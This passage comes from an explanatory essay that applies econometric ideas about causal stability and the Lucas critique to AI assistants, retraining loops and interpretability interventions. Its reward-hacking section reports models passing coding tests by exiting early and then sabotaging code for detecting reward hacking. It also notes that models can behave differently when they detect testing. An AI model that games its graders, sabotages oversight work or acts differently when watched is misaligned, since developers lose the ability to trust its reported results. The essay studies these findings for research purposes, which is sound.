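Hoover's method compares two variables and relies on a detailed history. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) developed a method that handles many candidate causes and needs less history. The analyst chooses a target, such as approval, and divides the data into environments, which can be experiments, periods or groups that differ in unknown ways. The key assumption is that some set of candidates predicts the target in the same way in every environment, with the same coefficients and the same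 distribution of errors. The target's direct causes form such a set if the changes between environments do not act directly on the target and no hidden variable confounds the relationship.

In its linear form, the algorithm has three steps:

1. For every subset of the candidates, including the empty one, test whether the regression of the target on that subset is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
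3. Report the candidates that belong to every subset kept.

Adding a variable to the length example shows why the last step takes only the common members. The new variable, *T*, measures how warmly the user thanks the assistant. Thanks are an effect of approval, with *T* = *A* + *t*, where *t* is unrelated to everything else and has a variance of 1. The candidates are length and thanks, and the environments are the two from the earlier table in which length has variances of 1 and 4. With enough data, the tests would come out as follows.

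| Predictors of approval | Variance of length 1 | Variance of length 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of approval 1.25 | Variance of approval 2 | Fails |
| Length | Slope 0.5 | Slope 0.5 | Passes |
| Thanks | Slope 0.56 | Slope 0.67 | Fails |
| Length and thanks | Slopes 0.25 and 0.5 | Slopes 0.25 and 0.5 | Passes |

Thanks belong to one subset that passes, although they don't cause approval. Length belongs to both, so the algorithm reports length alone.

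If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, the method's reported list includes a non-cause at most 5% of the time. This holds because the set of true direct causes is one of the subsets tested, so it passes at least 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, the algorithm reports only members of that set. The guarantee therefore needs no correction for the number of subsets. However, that number doubles with each added candidate, which makes the method slow when there are many candidates.

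The guarantee limits false claims but does not ensure that the algorithm finds every cause. With a single environment, the empty subset passes, so the algorithm returns no causes. It can identify more causes when there are more environments and when they differ more from each other.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the idea with data on gene activity, some from ordinary cells and some from cells in which experimenters had disabled other genes. The activity of one gene varied much more in the altered cells, but its relationship to the activity of a second gene did not differ detectably between the two groups. The second gene is therefore a possible cause of the first gene's activity, and the algorithm would report it unless some other subset without it also passed.

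The analyst doesn't need to know which variables changed between environments, only that nothing altered the target's own mechanism. The assumption also fails if the target feeds back into the variables that affect it. An analyst who pooled logs without dates therefore couldn't use this method on the service from the previous section that adjusts the length it aims for after each rating.

These assumptions are hard to check. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) welcomes the method but notes that analysts can rarely validate a causal finding with the data at hand, and so may not know whether to trust it. New interventions are one way to check. Khanzadeh and colleagues issue certificates stating that the explanations they have not ruled out all agree with the network on every intervention up to a given size. A certificate is reliable if the true explanation was among the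 original candidates. In some networks it wasn't, because the network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random then refuted 69% of the certificates that covered that unit and missed the rest.

### When both processes change

Each column of Hoover's table has a different stable distribution. An analyst who knew that exactly one process had changed could therefore tell from the pattern which process it was and which way causation ran. The analyst needs the history as grounds for believing that only one process changed.

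A single event could change all four numbers in the length example from their starting values, raising the target length *b* to 6.4 and *a* to 1.25, and changing the variance of *v* to 1.6 and the variance of *e* to 2.5. Length would still cause approval, but length given approval would keep the same intercept, slope and variance (3.2, 0.4 and 0.8), while the other three distributions would change. Anyone who assumed that only one process had changed would wrongly conclude that approval causes length. Invariant causal prediction, with length as its target, would also report approval as a cause. Its guarantee would not apply, because the event changed the mechanism that sets length.

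This error occurs only if the four numbers change together in a specific way, which is unlikely to happen by chance. More often, an event that affects both processes changes all four distributions, so the analyst learns nothing about the direction of causation.

Hoover discusses a more general doubt raised by the economist Christopher Sims, who argued that true changes of regime are rare and that most supposed ones are events within a larger regime. Hoover accepts this for routine decisions, such as when the Federal Reserve resets the discount rate under its existing policy. But he counts a change in the Fed's operating procedures or in the variables it targets as a new regime, while Sims would still see it as an event within the larger one.

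The difference matters because a larger regime can link the two processes. Suppose that whenever users become harder to please, the operator instructs the assistant to write longer answers. The instruction changes the distribution of length just after approval at any given length has fallen, but it didn't cause that fall. An analyst who treated the instruction as an outside change to the length process would wrongly reject the view that length causes approval.

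Hoover replies that some policy changes are so rare that people can't assign them well-defined probabilities, and that Sims's view, taken to its limit, leaves little room for advice about policy. He concedes that no simple empirical test could decide between the two views, but he would reconsider if somebody found a single, more complicated model that stayed stable through all the supposed changes of regime. Part of the question is easier to answer in a chat service, because an operator usually knows whether she changed the instructions because of falling ratings or for an unrelated reason, such as a new legal requirement, and can record the reason at the time.

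### Hidden common causes

Difficulty can affect both length and approval without appearing in the logs. Suppose that it makes *v* and *e* correlate, with a covariance of 0.5, while all the other numbers keep their starting values. The slope of approval on length is now 1.0, the true effect of 0.5 plus another 0.5 from difficulty. If the operator adds random variation to length until its variance is 4, the slope falls to 0.625. Length causes approval here, yet the relationship that should have been stable has changed. (Hoover's remedy, when the common cause is observable, is to include it in the regressions.)

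The test can also point to a cause that doesn't exist. Suppose length has no effect on approval, and difficulty alone produces the correlation between them. When the operator adds random variation to length, the distribution of approval stays the same and the other three distributions change. In Hoover's table, this is the pattern for approval causing length. If users then become more generous with their ratings for an unrelated reason, only the distribution of length stays the same, which is the pattern for length causing approval. Either change alone would mislead an analyst who assumed that one of the two must cause the other, but both changes together show that neither does.

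Stable marginal distributions therefore give stronger evidence against causation than for it. If the distribution of approval doesn't change when the operator changes the length process, length has no effect on approval, unless two effects happen to cancel. Similarly, in Hoover's study, a hidden common cause is less likely to undermine the finding that money does not directly cause prices than the finding that prices cause money.

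Tobias Henschen argues in *The in-principle inconclusiveness of causal evidence in macroeconomics* that such doubts defeat the test when economists apply it to a national economy. One of his examples is the period after 1928, which Friedman and Anna Schwartz described as a "quasi-controlled experiment". Benjamin Strong, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, died that year. Monetary policy tightened, and both the money supply and the economy shrank. Friedman and Schwartz took this as strong evidence that monetary changes had an independent effect.

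Henschen offers a rival explanation, based on work by Robert King and Charles Plosser. Pessimistic firms might first have decided to produce less, then reduced their money holdings, and only afterward cut production. Money would then shrink before output without causing output to fall, so the order of events doesn't show whether money caused the fall. Researchers can't measure such decisions reliably, because firms' survey answers are hard to verify, so they can't include the decisions in a regression.

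He concludes that Hoover's test implicitly relies on conditions 3 and 4 from the first section, which exclude other routes from the intervention to the outcome. He limits this conclusion to current macroeconomics, where economies are few and diverse and nobody can randomly assign monetary policies to them. A chat service can have thousands of conversations a day, and its operator can toss a coin for each one. Randomizing guards against hidden common causes such as difficulty, but she must still ensure that her instruction changes only length. Outsiders who can only compare a service before and after a change are closer to the economist's position.

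### Does invariance mark causation?

A relationship can pass the test perfectly without being causal. Suppose that difficulty alone determines length, with *L* = *D*, and that *A* = 0.5*D* + *e*, where *D* has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. Length has no effect on approval, but the logs look exactly as they do in the first example. If a more varied group of users arrives and the variance of difficulty rises to 4, all four distributions change exactly as they did when the operator randomized length. The slope of approval on length stays at 0.5, so the test suggests that length causes approval, even though asking for longer answers would not raise approval.

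The philosopher Nancy Cartwright uses a structure of this kind against both Hendry and Hoover in *Causality, Invariance, and Policy*. In her example, *z* causes both *x* and *y*. One parameter controls *z*, and another affects only *y*. The parameters of *x* are then a proper subset of the parameters of *y*, so Hoover's definition counts *x* as a cause of *y*, although they only share a cause. She objects that Hendry's definition relies on conditional probability, and one variable can predict another, even after a policy change, without causing it.

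A different kind of invariance does identify causal relationships. Cartwright considers systems of linear equations without feedback, in which each equation gives an effect in terms of its direct causes, and assumes that every true relationship among the variables follows from these equations. An equation is level invariant if it stays true whenever someone sets a variable on its right-hand side to any value and changes nothing else except that variable's effects. She cites a theorem from her 2007 book *Hunting Causes and Using Them* that every level-invariant equation in such a system is one of its causal laws.

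In the two-equation model, *A* = 0.5*L* + *e* remains true when the operator sets *L* to any value. Rearranging it gives *L* = 2*A* − 2*e*, which fits every row of the logs equally well. But if a bug records every rating as 10, *L* doesn't change and the rearranged equation becomes false. Similarly, the relationship between length and approval in the difficulty example holds when the mix of users changes but not when the operator sets the length herself.

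Cartwright doubts that this helps much in practice. The theorem concerns interventions that change only one variable, as in an ideal experiment, but real policies usually change several things together and sometimes the causal laws as well. Predicting the results of a real policy requires a relationship that is invariant under that policy, and such a relationship will predict correctly whether or not it is causal. In the difficulty example, an operator who expects a more varied group of users can predict their approval from the length of the answers they receive, even though length does not affect approval.

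Cartwright takes this as a reason to separate two questions, and finds both in a study of health and social status among older Americans by Peter Adams, Daniel McFadden and colleagues. They first tested whether status and health were correlated with other postulated causes held fixed, and then whether the correlation was the same throughout the period of their data. Cartwright reads the first as a test for causation, and the second as a weak check that the result would help predict the effects of a policy.

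She concludes that causal knowledge has no special value for prediction, because a causal relationship helps only if it is invariant, and an invariant non-causal relationship helps just as much. This is true under any single policy where both relationships hold. But an operator who wants to change approval by changing length needs a relationship that still holds when the operator sets the length, and the correlation produced by difficulty will not. To find out whether the observed relationship would hold, the operator needs a change that affected length but not the mix of users.

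## When does a reliable relationship break because the system has adapted?

An operator may establish that longer answers cause more approval, lengthen the answers, and still see the relationship change because people and models respond to her intervention. Econometricians discuss this problem under the name "autonomy". Ragnar Frisch used the term in a 1938 memorandum on Jan Tinbergen's research for the League of Nations. Hendry and Morgan (2012) published the memorandum as *Autonomy of Economic Relations*. A speaker in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* describes Frisch's concept as a feature of the economy, such as a coefficient, that stays the same when other things change.

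Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, took the term "autonomy" from Frisch and explained it with a car. A driver could run speed tests on a flat, dry road to learn exactly how the car's top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle. The driver could then drive at any chosen speed, but would have learned nothing about the engine, and the relationship could fail as soon as any working part changed. The relationship therefore has little autonomy, even though pressing the pedal causes the car to go faster. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more autonomy because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens in the others.

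Haavelmo makes this exact by imagining all the structures an economy might conceivably have. A relation has more autonomy if it holds in more of them. Combining several relations gives what he calls a confluent relation, which never has more autonomy than the relations it came from and usually has less. Logic alone can't separate the original relations from the confluent ones, so the analyst needs to know something about the subject.

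A relation with little autonomy may still hold for years if the changes that would break it do not occur. Haavelmo distinguishes a factor's potential influence, the effect it would have if it varied, from its factual influence, how much its variation contributed to a particular set of data. A factor that never varied has no factual influence, so an analyst fitting the data can leave it out without loss until it varies. For example, an operator who has never edited her system prompt will find no evidence in her logs that the prompt matters.

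### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas gave a reason to expect low autonomy wherever people plan ahead. The large economic models of his time predicted the next state of the economy from its present state, current policy and random shocks, using coefficients estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, economists changed the policy in the model and kept the coefficients fixed. But the coefficients summarize decisions that households and firms made based on their expectations about policy. Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that people who learn of a new policy will change their expectations and therefore their decisions, so the coefficients will change too.

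A model of money and prices by Hoover, which *What is macroeconomic causality?* sets out, shows this in two equations:

*m* − *p* = *µ* − *α*(*p*ᵉ − *p*) + *ν*

*m* = *λ* + *m*(last) + *ε*

Here *m* and *p* are the logarithms of the money stock and the price level, and *p*ᵉ is the price level that people now expect for the next period. The constants are *µ* and *α*, with *α* positive, and the random errors *ν* and *ε* have means of zero. The first equation describes the demand for money. When people expect more inflation, they hold less money relative to prices, because it would lose value faster. The second equation is the central bank's rule, under which money grows at an average rate of *λ*.

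Suppose people have rational expectations, which means that they forecast as well as the model itself allows. They then expect prices to rise as fast as money, so *p*ᵉ − *p* equals *λ*. Substituting this into the first equation and solving for the price level gives

*p* = *m* − *µ* + *αλ* − *ν*.

(The article prints the last sign as a plus, but its first equation implies a minus. A passing shock *ν* also moves expected inflation slightly, so an exact solution divides *ν* by 1 + *α*. Neither point affects the intercept.)

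The central bank's *λ* now appears in the equation for prices. If *α* is 2 and the bank raises *λ* from 0.01 to 0.05, the intercept rises by 2 × 0.04 = 0.08, so prices are about 8% higher at any given amount of money. An analyst who kept the old equation would have the right slope but predict prices that are too low. Expectations make the distribution of prices given money change with monetary policy, which is the exception to the stability test mentioned earlier.

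The price equation is confluent in Haavelmo's sense, since it combines the demand for money with the bank's rule. The demand equation is more autonomous, because the same *µ* and *α* hold under both growth rates. The price equation can still survive changes to some parts of the rule. If the bank let money growth vary more around the same average, people would expect the same inflation as before, so the equation would still hold.

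Lucas estimated how large such errors could be in the case of a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The study he was criticizing had treated every credit as permanent, but a temporary credit also gives firms a reason to buy before the price goes back up. Switching on a credit that comes often but never lasts has (2 + *r* − *δ*)/(*r* + *δ*) times the effect of switching on a permanent one, where *r* is the cost of capital and *δ* is the depreciation rate. With *r* at 14% a year and *δ* at 15%, that ratio is about 7. For a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one, it is about 4.5. Both figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic delay to reduce the 4.5 somewhat.

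His best-known example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In his model, suppliers produce more than usual only when prices rise by more than they expected, because each mistakes part of the general rise for a rise in the relative price of their own goods. As long as average inflation stays the same, higher inflation reliably goes with higher output. If the government tries to use this relationship by permanently raising average inflation, suppliers come to expect the higher rate, and average output returns to its usual path.

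Lucas granted that the models he criticized were good at short-term forecasting. When their errors ran in one direction for a while, forecasters adjusted the intercepts, which kept the next forecast close even as people's behavior drifted. But accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy. Similarly, if an operator refits a model of user approval every week, it may predict next week's ratings well for years and still be wrong about what would happen if she changed how the assistant works.

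### Retraining the assistant on its ratings

In the earlier examples, the operator chose the target length *b* freely. Now suppose that a developer trains the model to maximize approval minus a penalty for length. An answer of length *L* gets *aL* in approval, where *a* is the users' taste for length. The penalty is *cL*²/2, where *c* reflects the price of computing and the time users spend reading. The difference, *aL* − *cL*²/2, is highest where another unit of length adds as much to the penalty as to approval. This happens when *a* = *cL*, so the model learns to aim for a length of *a*/*c*. If *c* is 0.125 and *a* is 0.5, that length is 4, the starting value used for the stability test.

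If *a* falls to 0.25, the model keeps writing answers with a mean length of 4 until the developer retrains it on new ratings, and then the mean falls to 2. The table holds the variation in length and the other influences on approval constant.

| Distribution | Start | Taste has changed, old weights | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L*: mean | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| *A* given *L*: slope | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
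| *A*: mean | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *L* given *A*: intercept, slope | 3.2, 0.4 | 3.76, 0.24 | 1.88, 0.24 |

Comparing the first two columns still gives the right answer. But comparing the first column with the last shows that length changed when the approval process changed, which in Hoover's table is a sign that approval causes length. If it did, the distribution of length given approval should have stayed the same, and it did not. An analyst who looked only at length would draw the wrong conclusion about how users respond to an answer. Checking all four distributions would avoid this error by showing that no column fits.

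Over several releases, though, approval does cause length. If a bug records every rating as 10 and the developer trains on those ratings, longer answers no longer get higher ratings than short ones, and the next release will write as little as it can. Adding one point to every rating is also an intervention on approval, but it would not change length, because training responds to the difference in ratings between long and short answers. Labeling each variable with its time removes the apparent contradiction, as it did for the service that adjusted its target after each conversation.

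Retraining can also create a relationship that looks better than the causal one. Suppose that users' taste differs from release to release and that training always fully adjusts answer length to match it. Mean approval is then *a* × *a*/*c*, which equals *cL*² because *a* = *cL*. Across releases, approval follows the curve 0.125*L*², with 2 at a length of 4 and 0.5 at a length of 2. If an operator instructs the present model, with *a* at 0.5, to write answers of length 6, the curve predicts approval of 4.5, but actual approval will be 3. The curve combines users' response to length with the developer's training rule, so it fails when something other than that rule sets the length.

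### Predictions that change what they predict

Users' taste may also change in response to the model. People who get long answers every day may tire of them or come to expect them, and the developer will then be training on reactions to the previous release. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this kind of loop in general. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

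Their framework starts with a distribution map, which assigns to each setting of the weights, *θ*, the data distribution D(*θ*) that would arise if a model with those weights were in use. The performative risk of *θ* is the model's average loss on D(*θ*). Weights are performatively stable if they minimize the average loss on the data they produce, with those data held fixed, so retraining gives the same weights. Weights are performatively optimal if no others have a lower performative risk. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that the risk at an optimum is never higher than at a stable point and can be lower.

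The length example shows the difference if users tire of long answers, so that their taste depends on the length they are used to, with *a* = 0.75 − 0.0625*L*. Each retraining takes the present taste as given and sets the new length to *a*/*c*, or 6 − 0.5*L*. Starting from 2, successive releases have target lengths of 5, 3.5, 4.25 and 3.875, and they converge to the stable length of 4, where the net value is 1. A developer who allowed for the users' response would have chosen a length of 3, with a net value of 1.125. Retraining does not settle there, because at a length of 3 the current ratings make longer answers look better.

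Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at a rate of at least some positive number *γ*, and the distribution map is insensitive enough. The map is insensitive enough when *s* is less than *γ*/*β*, where *s* limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the weights, and *β* limits how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss. In the length example, *γ* is *c*, *β* is 1 and *s* is the size of the users' response, 0.0625, which is below 0.125. If the response is four times as large, with *a* = 1.5 − 0.25*L*, the stable length is still 4, but retraining from a release with length 5 produces lengths of 2, then 8, then the shortest possible.

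Even when retraining converges, the result can be poor. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the point with the highest performative risk. The same can happen in the length example. Suppose users value length only because they are used to it, with *a* = 0.1*L*. Starting from a length of 4, retraining aims for 3.2, then 2.56, and approaches zero. The net value at any length is 0.0375*L*², so every cut lowers it, and retraining converges to the length with the lowest value.

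Later work relaxes the conditions or speeds up convergence. A neural network's loss is rarely convex in its weights, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines the distribution map in terms of the network's predictions rather than its weights. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) finds that retraining converges better when it also uses data from earlier rounds. In the first length example, training on the average of the last two tastes would dampen the swings around 4.

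Some predictions are made so that people can prevent the predicted outcome. In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) simulate an alarm that flags people whose predicted risk of a bad outcome exceeds one half, so that someone can step in. The first version learns from data collected without an alarm, and it works. The second learns from data collected while the first was in use, when intervention kept the people at highest risk from harm. It therefore rates those people as safe, nobody steps in, and the bad outcomes return. By the same logic, a third version trained on those outcomes would work again. Because the response jumps at the threshold, no limit on the map's sensitivity applies here.

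Boeken and colleagues call the resulting error performative bias, the difference between a given person's expected outcome when the system is in use and when it is not. They prove that if nobody can randomize the system's deployment, an analyst cannot correct this bias using the causal model alone. The analyst also needs measurements, taken both with and without the system, of variables that account for its whole effect on the outcome, such as what the staff did for each patient.

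All of this work uses a map to describe how people respond, with little explanation of why. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts this approach with models that derive each person's response from what that person wants. An analyst can estimate the map without knowing anyone's motives, but it then has the weakness that Lucas found in the old forecasting models. If users tire of long answers because they read them on their phones, a map estimated this year will fail when they move to larger screens.

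In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) measures a related failure by training neural networks to predict a simulated economy's next state from its present one. The networks did well under conditions like those in their training data and much worse after large shocks or a change in the policy rule. Training the same networks on data generated under many possible rules cut the errors after a rule change by a factor of 10 to 280 in economies where the new rule led to unfamiliar states. Xu used the same structural model to generate the extra data and to score the predictions, so the gains show how much a correct structural model helps someone who has one, and a developer doesn't have one for her users.

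### Changing the training while reward hacking stays the same

In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and strengthening the behavior that scored well. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write working code may end the test program early with a signal that all the tests passed. Several experiments in 2025 tested whether learning to reward hack makes a model misbehave in other ways, and whether that link holds when the training presents the hack differently.

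In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic started with a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant. They taught it about possible hacks, either through extra training documents or through the prompt, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks they knew could be hacked. The model learned to hack, and at about the same time its scores worsened on tests of different kinds of misconduct, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases, although nothing in the training had rewarded sabotage.

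When the researchers prevented the model from learning to hack, the wider misconduct did not appear, which supports the conclusion that hacking causes it. But the amount of misconduct also depended on how the system prompt used in training presented hacking. When the researchers added a line presenting it as acceptable or even welcome, the model still hacked just as much, in more than 99% of cases by the end, yet the wider misconduct was 75% to 90% lower than without the line.

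The effect of hacking on a model's other behavior therefore depends on the training prompt, just as the intercept of the price equation in Hoover's model depends on the central bank's rule. Two developers could record the same rate of hacking in training and end up with very different models, so the rate alone is a poor predictor of what else a model has learned.

MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with being bad in other ways, and that rewarding it for cheating therefore pushed it toward a generally bad character. If the prompt invites cheating, cheating no longer implies that character. The result fits this explanation but doesn't test the association directly.

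Two papers from October 2025, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, studied the same technique in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate a fixed set of example answers. This comparison is cleaner because the two versions of the training data differ only in the instructions before the answers. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the finished model, tested without that prompt, answered in English but still wrote in capitals. They found that similar prompts also reduced the broad misconduct that can follow from training on examples that are bad in one narrow way.

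Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues trained models on programs that passed the given tests but failed on other inputs. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model was less likely to write them later without being asked. Across four settings, the technique reduced the unwanted behavior without much loss of the skills the training was meant to teach.

Tan and colleagues propose a different mechanism from Anthropic's. If the prompt already makes the model likely to answer in Spanish, training on Spanish examples should do little to change the weights. Wichers and colleagues found that a prompt works better the more strongly it produces the behavior before training, which seems to favor this explanation. But it may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own attempts and the prompt also affects how often it tries a hack. Testing a prompt that permits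 hacking without making it more likely would help distinguish the two explanations. Such a prompt should reduce wider misconduct if Anthropic's explanation is right, but have little effect if Tan and colleagues' is.

It is also unclear whether the Anthropic experiment held the behavior constant. The code that ends the test program early may be the same in both versions, but in one the model is following an instruction and in the other it is exploiting a flaw in the grader. If hacking against the developer's wishes causes the wider misconduct, the added line removed that cause and left only behavior that looks like it. On that reading, the relationship between unwelcome hacking and misconduct is stable, and the mistake was to define the variable by the code alone. The results so far fit either description, and in both cases a developer needs to know the training prompt to predict what a model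 has learned.

### Does gradient descent look ahead?

The firms and households in the Lucas critique respond to a policy as soon as they learn about it. In the money model, prices rise by the full 8% when people learn of the new growth rate, before the extra money arrives. By contrast, gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to improve its score, uses only the examples and scores it receives. Relationships that break because a network has adapted therefore break when the network is updated. In the length example, the answers got shorter only after retraining.

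Hoover notes that David Hendry distinguishes feedforward mechanisms, in which people act on forecasts, from feedback mechanisms, in which they react to what has already happened. Retraining on past ratings is a feedback mechanism. The difference is testable. If a relationship survives a change in the process behind its predictors, people were probably not forecasting that process.

Lucas's method for predicting a response also carries over only in part. He derived what firms would do from what they wanted, assuming that they chose the best option. The formula *a*/*c* relies on the same assumption about training. It may predict length well, because the score rewards length directly. But the reward-hacking experiments show that models learn much that the score doesn't measure. Adding the line to the prompt didn't change how much reward the hacks received, but it changed how the model behaved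 elsewhere, which nobody could have derived from the reward alone. To predict such effects, a developer has to train the model with and without the change and compare the results.

A model with fixed weights can still respond immediately to new conditions in its input. When told in the system prompt that users now pay by the word, many models will write less without retraining, because they have learned to adjust to such information. A model can also adjust its behavior when it detects that someone is testing it. An analyst who relies on fixed weights should therefore also check that the inputs have not changed.

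The people around the model are much closer to the agents Lucas had in mind. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, distinguish adaptation by individuals, by institutions and by other AI systems. For example, job applicants rewrite their résumés for screening software, regulators revise their rules for algorithmic trading, and pricing programs learn from one another's prices. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the harder a system exploits a regularity, the faster others will adapt and destroy that regularity. Their position paper supports this claim with examples and a formal argument rather than an experiment. They also observe that AI developers can change a model in days, while institutions may take months or years to respond. A short trial could therefore miss most of their response.

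Announcing a change can affect people's behavior more than the change itself. If an operator tells users that their ratings will train the next release, those who like long answers may immediately start giving them top marks. The slope of approval on length will then rise, even though neither the answers nor anyone's enjoyment of them has changed. If the operator records the dates of the announcement and the release separately, she can see which one the rise followed.

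## What do interventions inside a network show, and what do they leave undecided?

Users and developers adapt to a model over weeks or years, but nothing adapts while a network with fixed weights processes a single text. A researcher who changes one activation and reruns the text can therefore attribute any difference in the output probabilities to that change. She still has to find out what the activation represents, as in the earlier example of difficulty and the user's manner. Incompatible interpretations can pass the same tests.

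### Reading a concept from activations

A probe is a small, usually linear classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. To test whether an assistant's activations encode how hard a question is, a researcher labels many questions as easy or hard and records each one's activations at one layer. She then trains the probe on most of the questions and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the accuracy is high, she can read difficulty from that layer, but she has not yet shown that the network uses that information.

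Suppose a layer contains two activations, *h*₁ and *h*₂, that both equal the difficulty of the question, and the length of the answer is 2*h*₁. A probe for difficulty works equally well on either. Raising *h*₁ by one unit makes the answer two units longer, while raising *h*₂ changes nothing, because no later part of the network uses it. The probe measures an association, p(difficulty | *h*), and the intervention measures p(length | do(*h*)).

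A probe can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a probe on the activations of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers in place of its learned weights. The probe still did better than chance at telling positive from negative sentences in film reviews. Random weights can scramble the words of a text without erasing them, so a probe can learn for itself which scrambled words go with praise. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to photographs of people.)

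### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes the contribution of one component, such as a neuron or a layer. The researcher runs the network on a text and records the output, then runs it on the same text again but replaces the component's activation before later layers use it. The new value may be zero, the component's average over many texts, or its value on an unrelated text. The difference between the two outputs is the effect of the ablation.

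In activation patching, the researcher takes the new value from a run on a comparison text. Given the text "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the bag to", a competent model will continue with "Anna". If the second "Ben" is changed to "Anna", the model should continue with "Ben". The researcher scores each run by the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Ben", where a logit is the number the network computes for a token before converting it to a probability. A score of *s* means that "Anna" is *e*ˢ times as likely as "Ben". With invented numbers, the three runs might look like this:

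| Run | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: Ben gives the bag | 3 | 20 to 1 for "Anna" |
| Altered: Anna gives the bag | −2 | 7.4 to 1 for "Ben" |
| Patched: altered text, with one layer's activation at the last word copied from the clean run | 2 | 7.4 to 1 for "Anna" |

The share of the difference that the patch restores is

(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses this formula but sets results below zero to zero and results above one to one. This simplifies the statistics but hides patches that do harm. For example, a patched score of −3 would give a share of −0.2, which would be recorded as zero. The shares for different components need not add up to one. If an early layer passes its information to a later one, patching either layer alone may restore 80%.

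The direction of the patch matters too. Suppose two components, *p* and *q*, both equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the altered run.

| How the output depends on *p* and *q* | Copy clean *p* into the altered run | Copy altered *p* into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: output = max(*p*, *q*) | Restores everything | Changes nothing |
| Both are needed: output = min(*p*, *q*) | Restores nothing | Removes everything |

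Patching in a component's activity from the clean run tests whether the component is sufficient for the behavior, and patching it in from the altered run tests whether the component is necessary. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that researchers often show only that changing some components is enough to shift the behavior, then call those components "the mechanism". They endorse earlier advice to patch in both directions. Even patching both ways would not show that no other components can produce the behavior.

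Steering adds a vector to the activations at one layer while the model writes. Developers have used it, for example, to make a model less likely to recognize a test. To find a vector for length, a researcher might average the activations over many long answers and subtract the average over short ones. She then adds the vector at different strengths and measures how long the answers are. If they get longer as the strength increases, she can control length with the vector, but it may also change other things. If it makes the tone warmer, for instance, then using it to test how length affects approval violates condition 3. Joshi and colleagues therefore separate the claim that a vector controls a behavior from the claim that the model represents the concept along that vector.

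### States that no text produces

An intervention can put a network into a state that it never reaches on real text. Suppose a component's activation *h* lies between 5 and 7 on every real text, and a later unit adds 10 × max(0, 4 − *h*) to the output. On real texts the unit adds nothing. When the researcher ablates the component by setting *h* to zero, the unit adds 40, and the component looks important. In Haavelmo's terms, the component has potential influence but no factual influence. Replacing an activation with its average can cause the same problem, since an activation that is always −1 or 1 may have an average of 0, a value it never takes.

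Interchange interventions avoid such values. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define them as interventions that set a variable to the value it would take on some other actual input, and note that they are sometimes called activation patching. However, a value from a real run can still create a new combination of values when the rest of the network is processing a different text.

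The problem is worse when a researcher patches only one direction in the activations. Suppose *u* is −1 or 1 depending on which name comes first, but nothing later in the network depends on it, while *w* drives the output but is 0 on every text. Then (*u*, *w*) is (−1, 0) in the altered run and (1, 0) in the clean run. Patching the direction that weights *u* and *w* equally adds the same amount to both so that their sum matches the clean run. The sum has to rise from −1 to 1, so each rises by 1 and (−1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The output changes because *w* is now 1, although it was 0 in both original runs.

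*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over pathways of this kind. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that patching can activate a dormant pathway and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still helps researchers predict and manipulate the model. Both can be right, as in the example, where the direction lets researchers control the output but has no part in how the network processes ordinary texts.

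### Three kinds of claim about refusal

Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using Judea Pearl's "ladder" of associations, interventions and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung of the ladder does not support a claim on a higher one. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Question | A positive answer supports | It does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: do activations at this layer predict refusal? | One can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
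| Intervention: does replacing them change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or it will work against new kinds of attack |
| Counterfactual: on one prompt that the model wrongly answered, would a given change have made it refuse? | The change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

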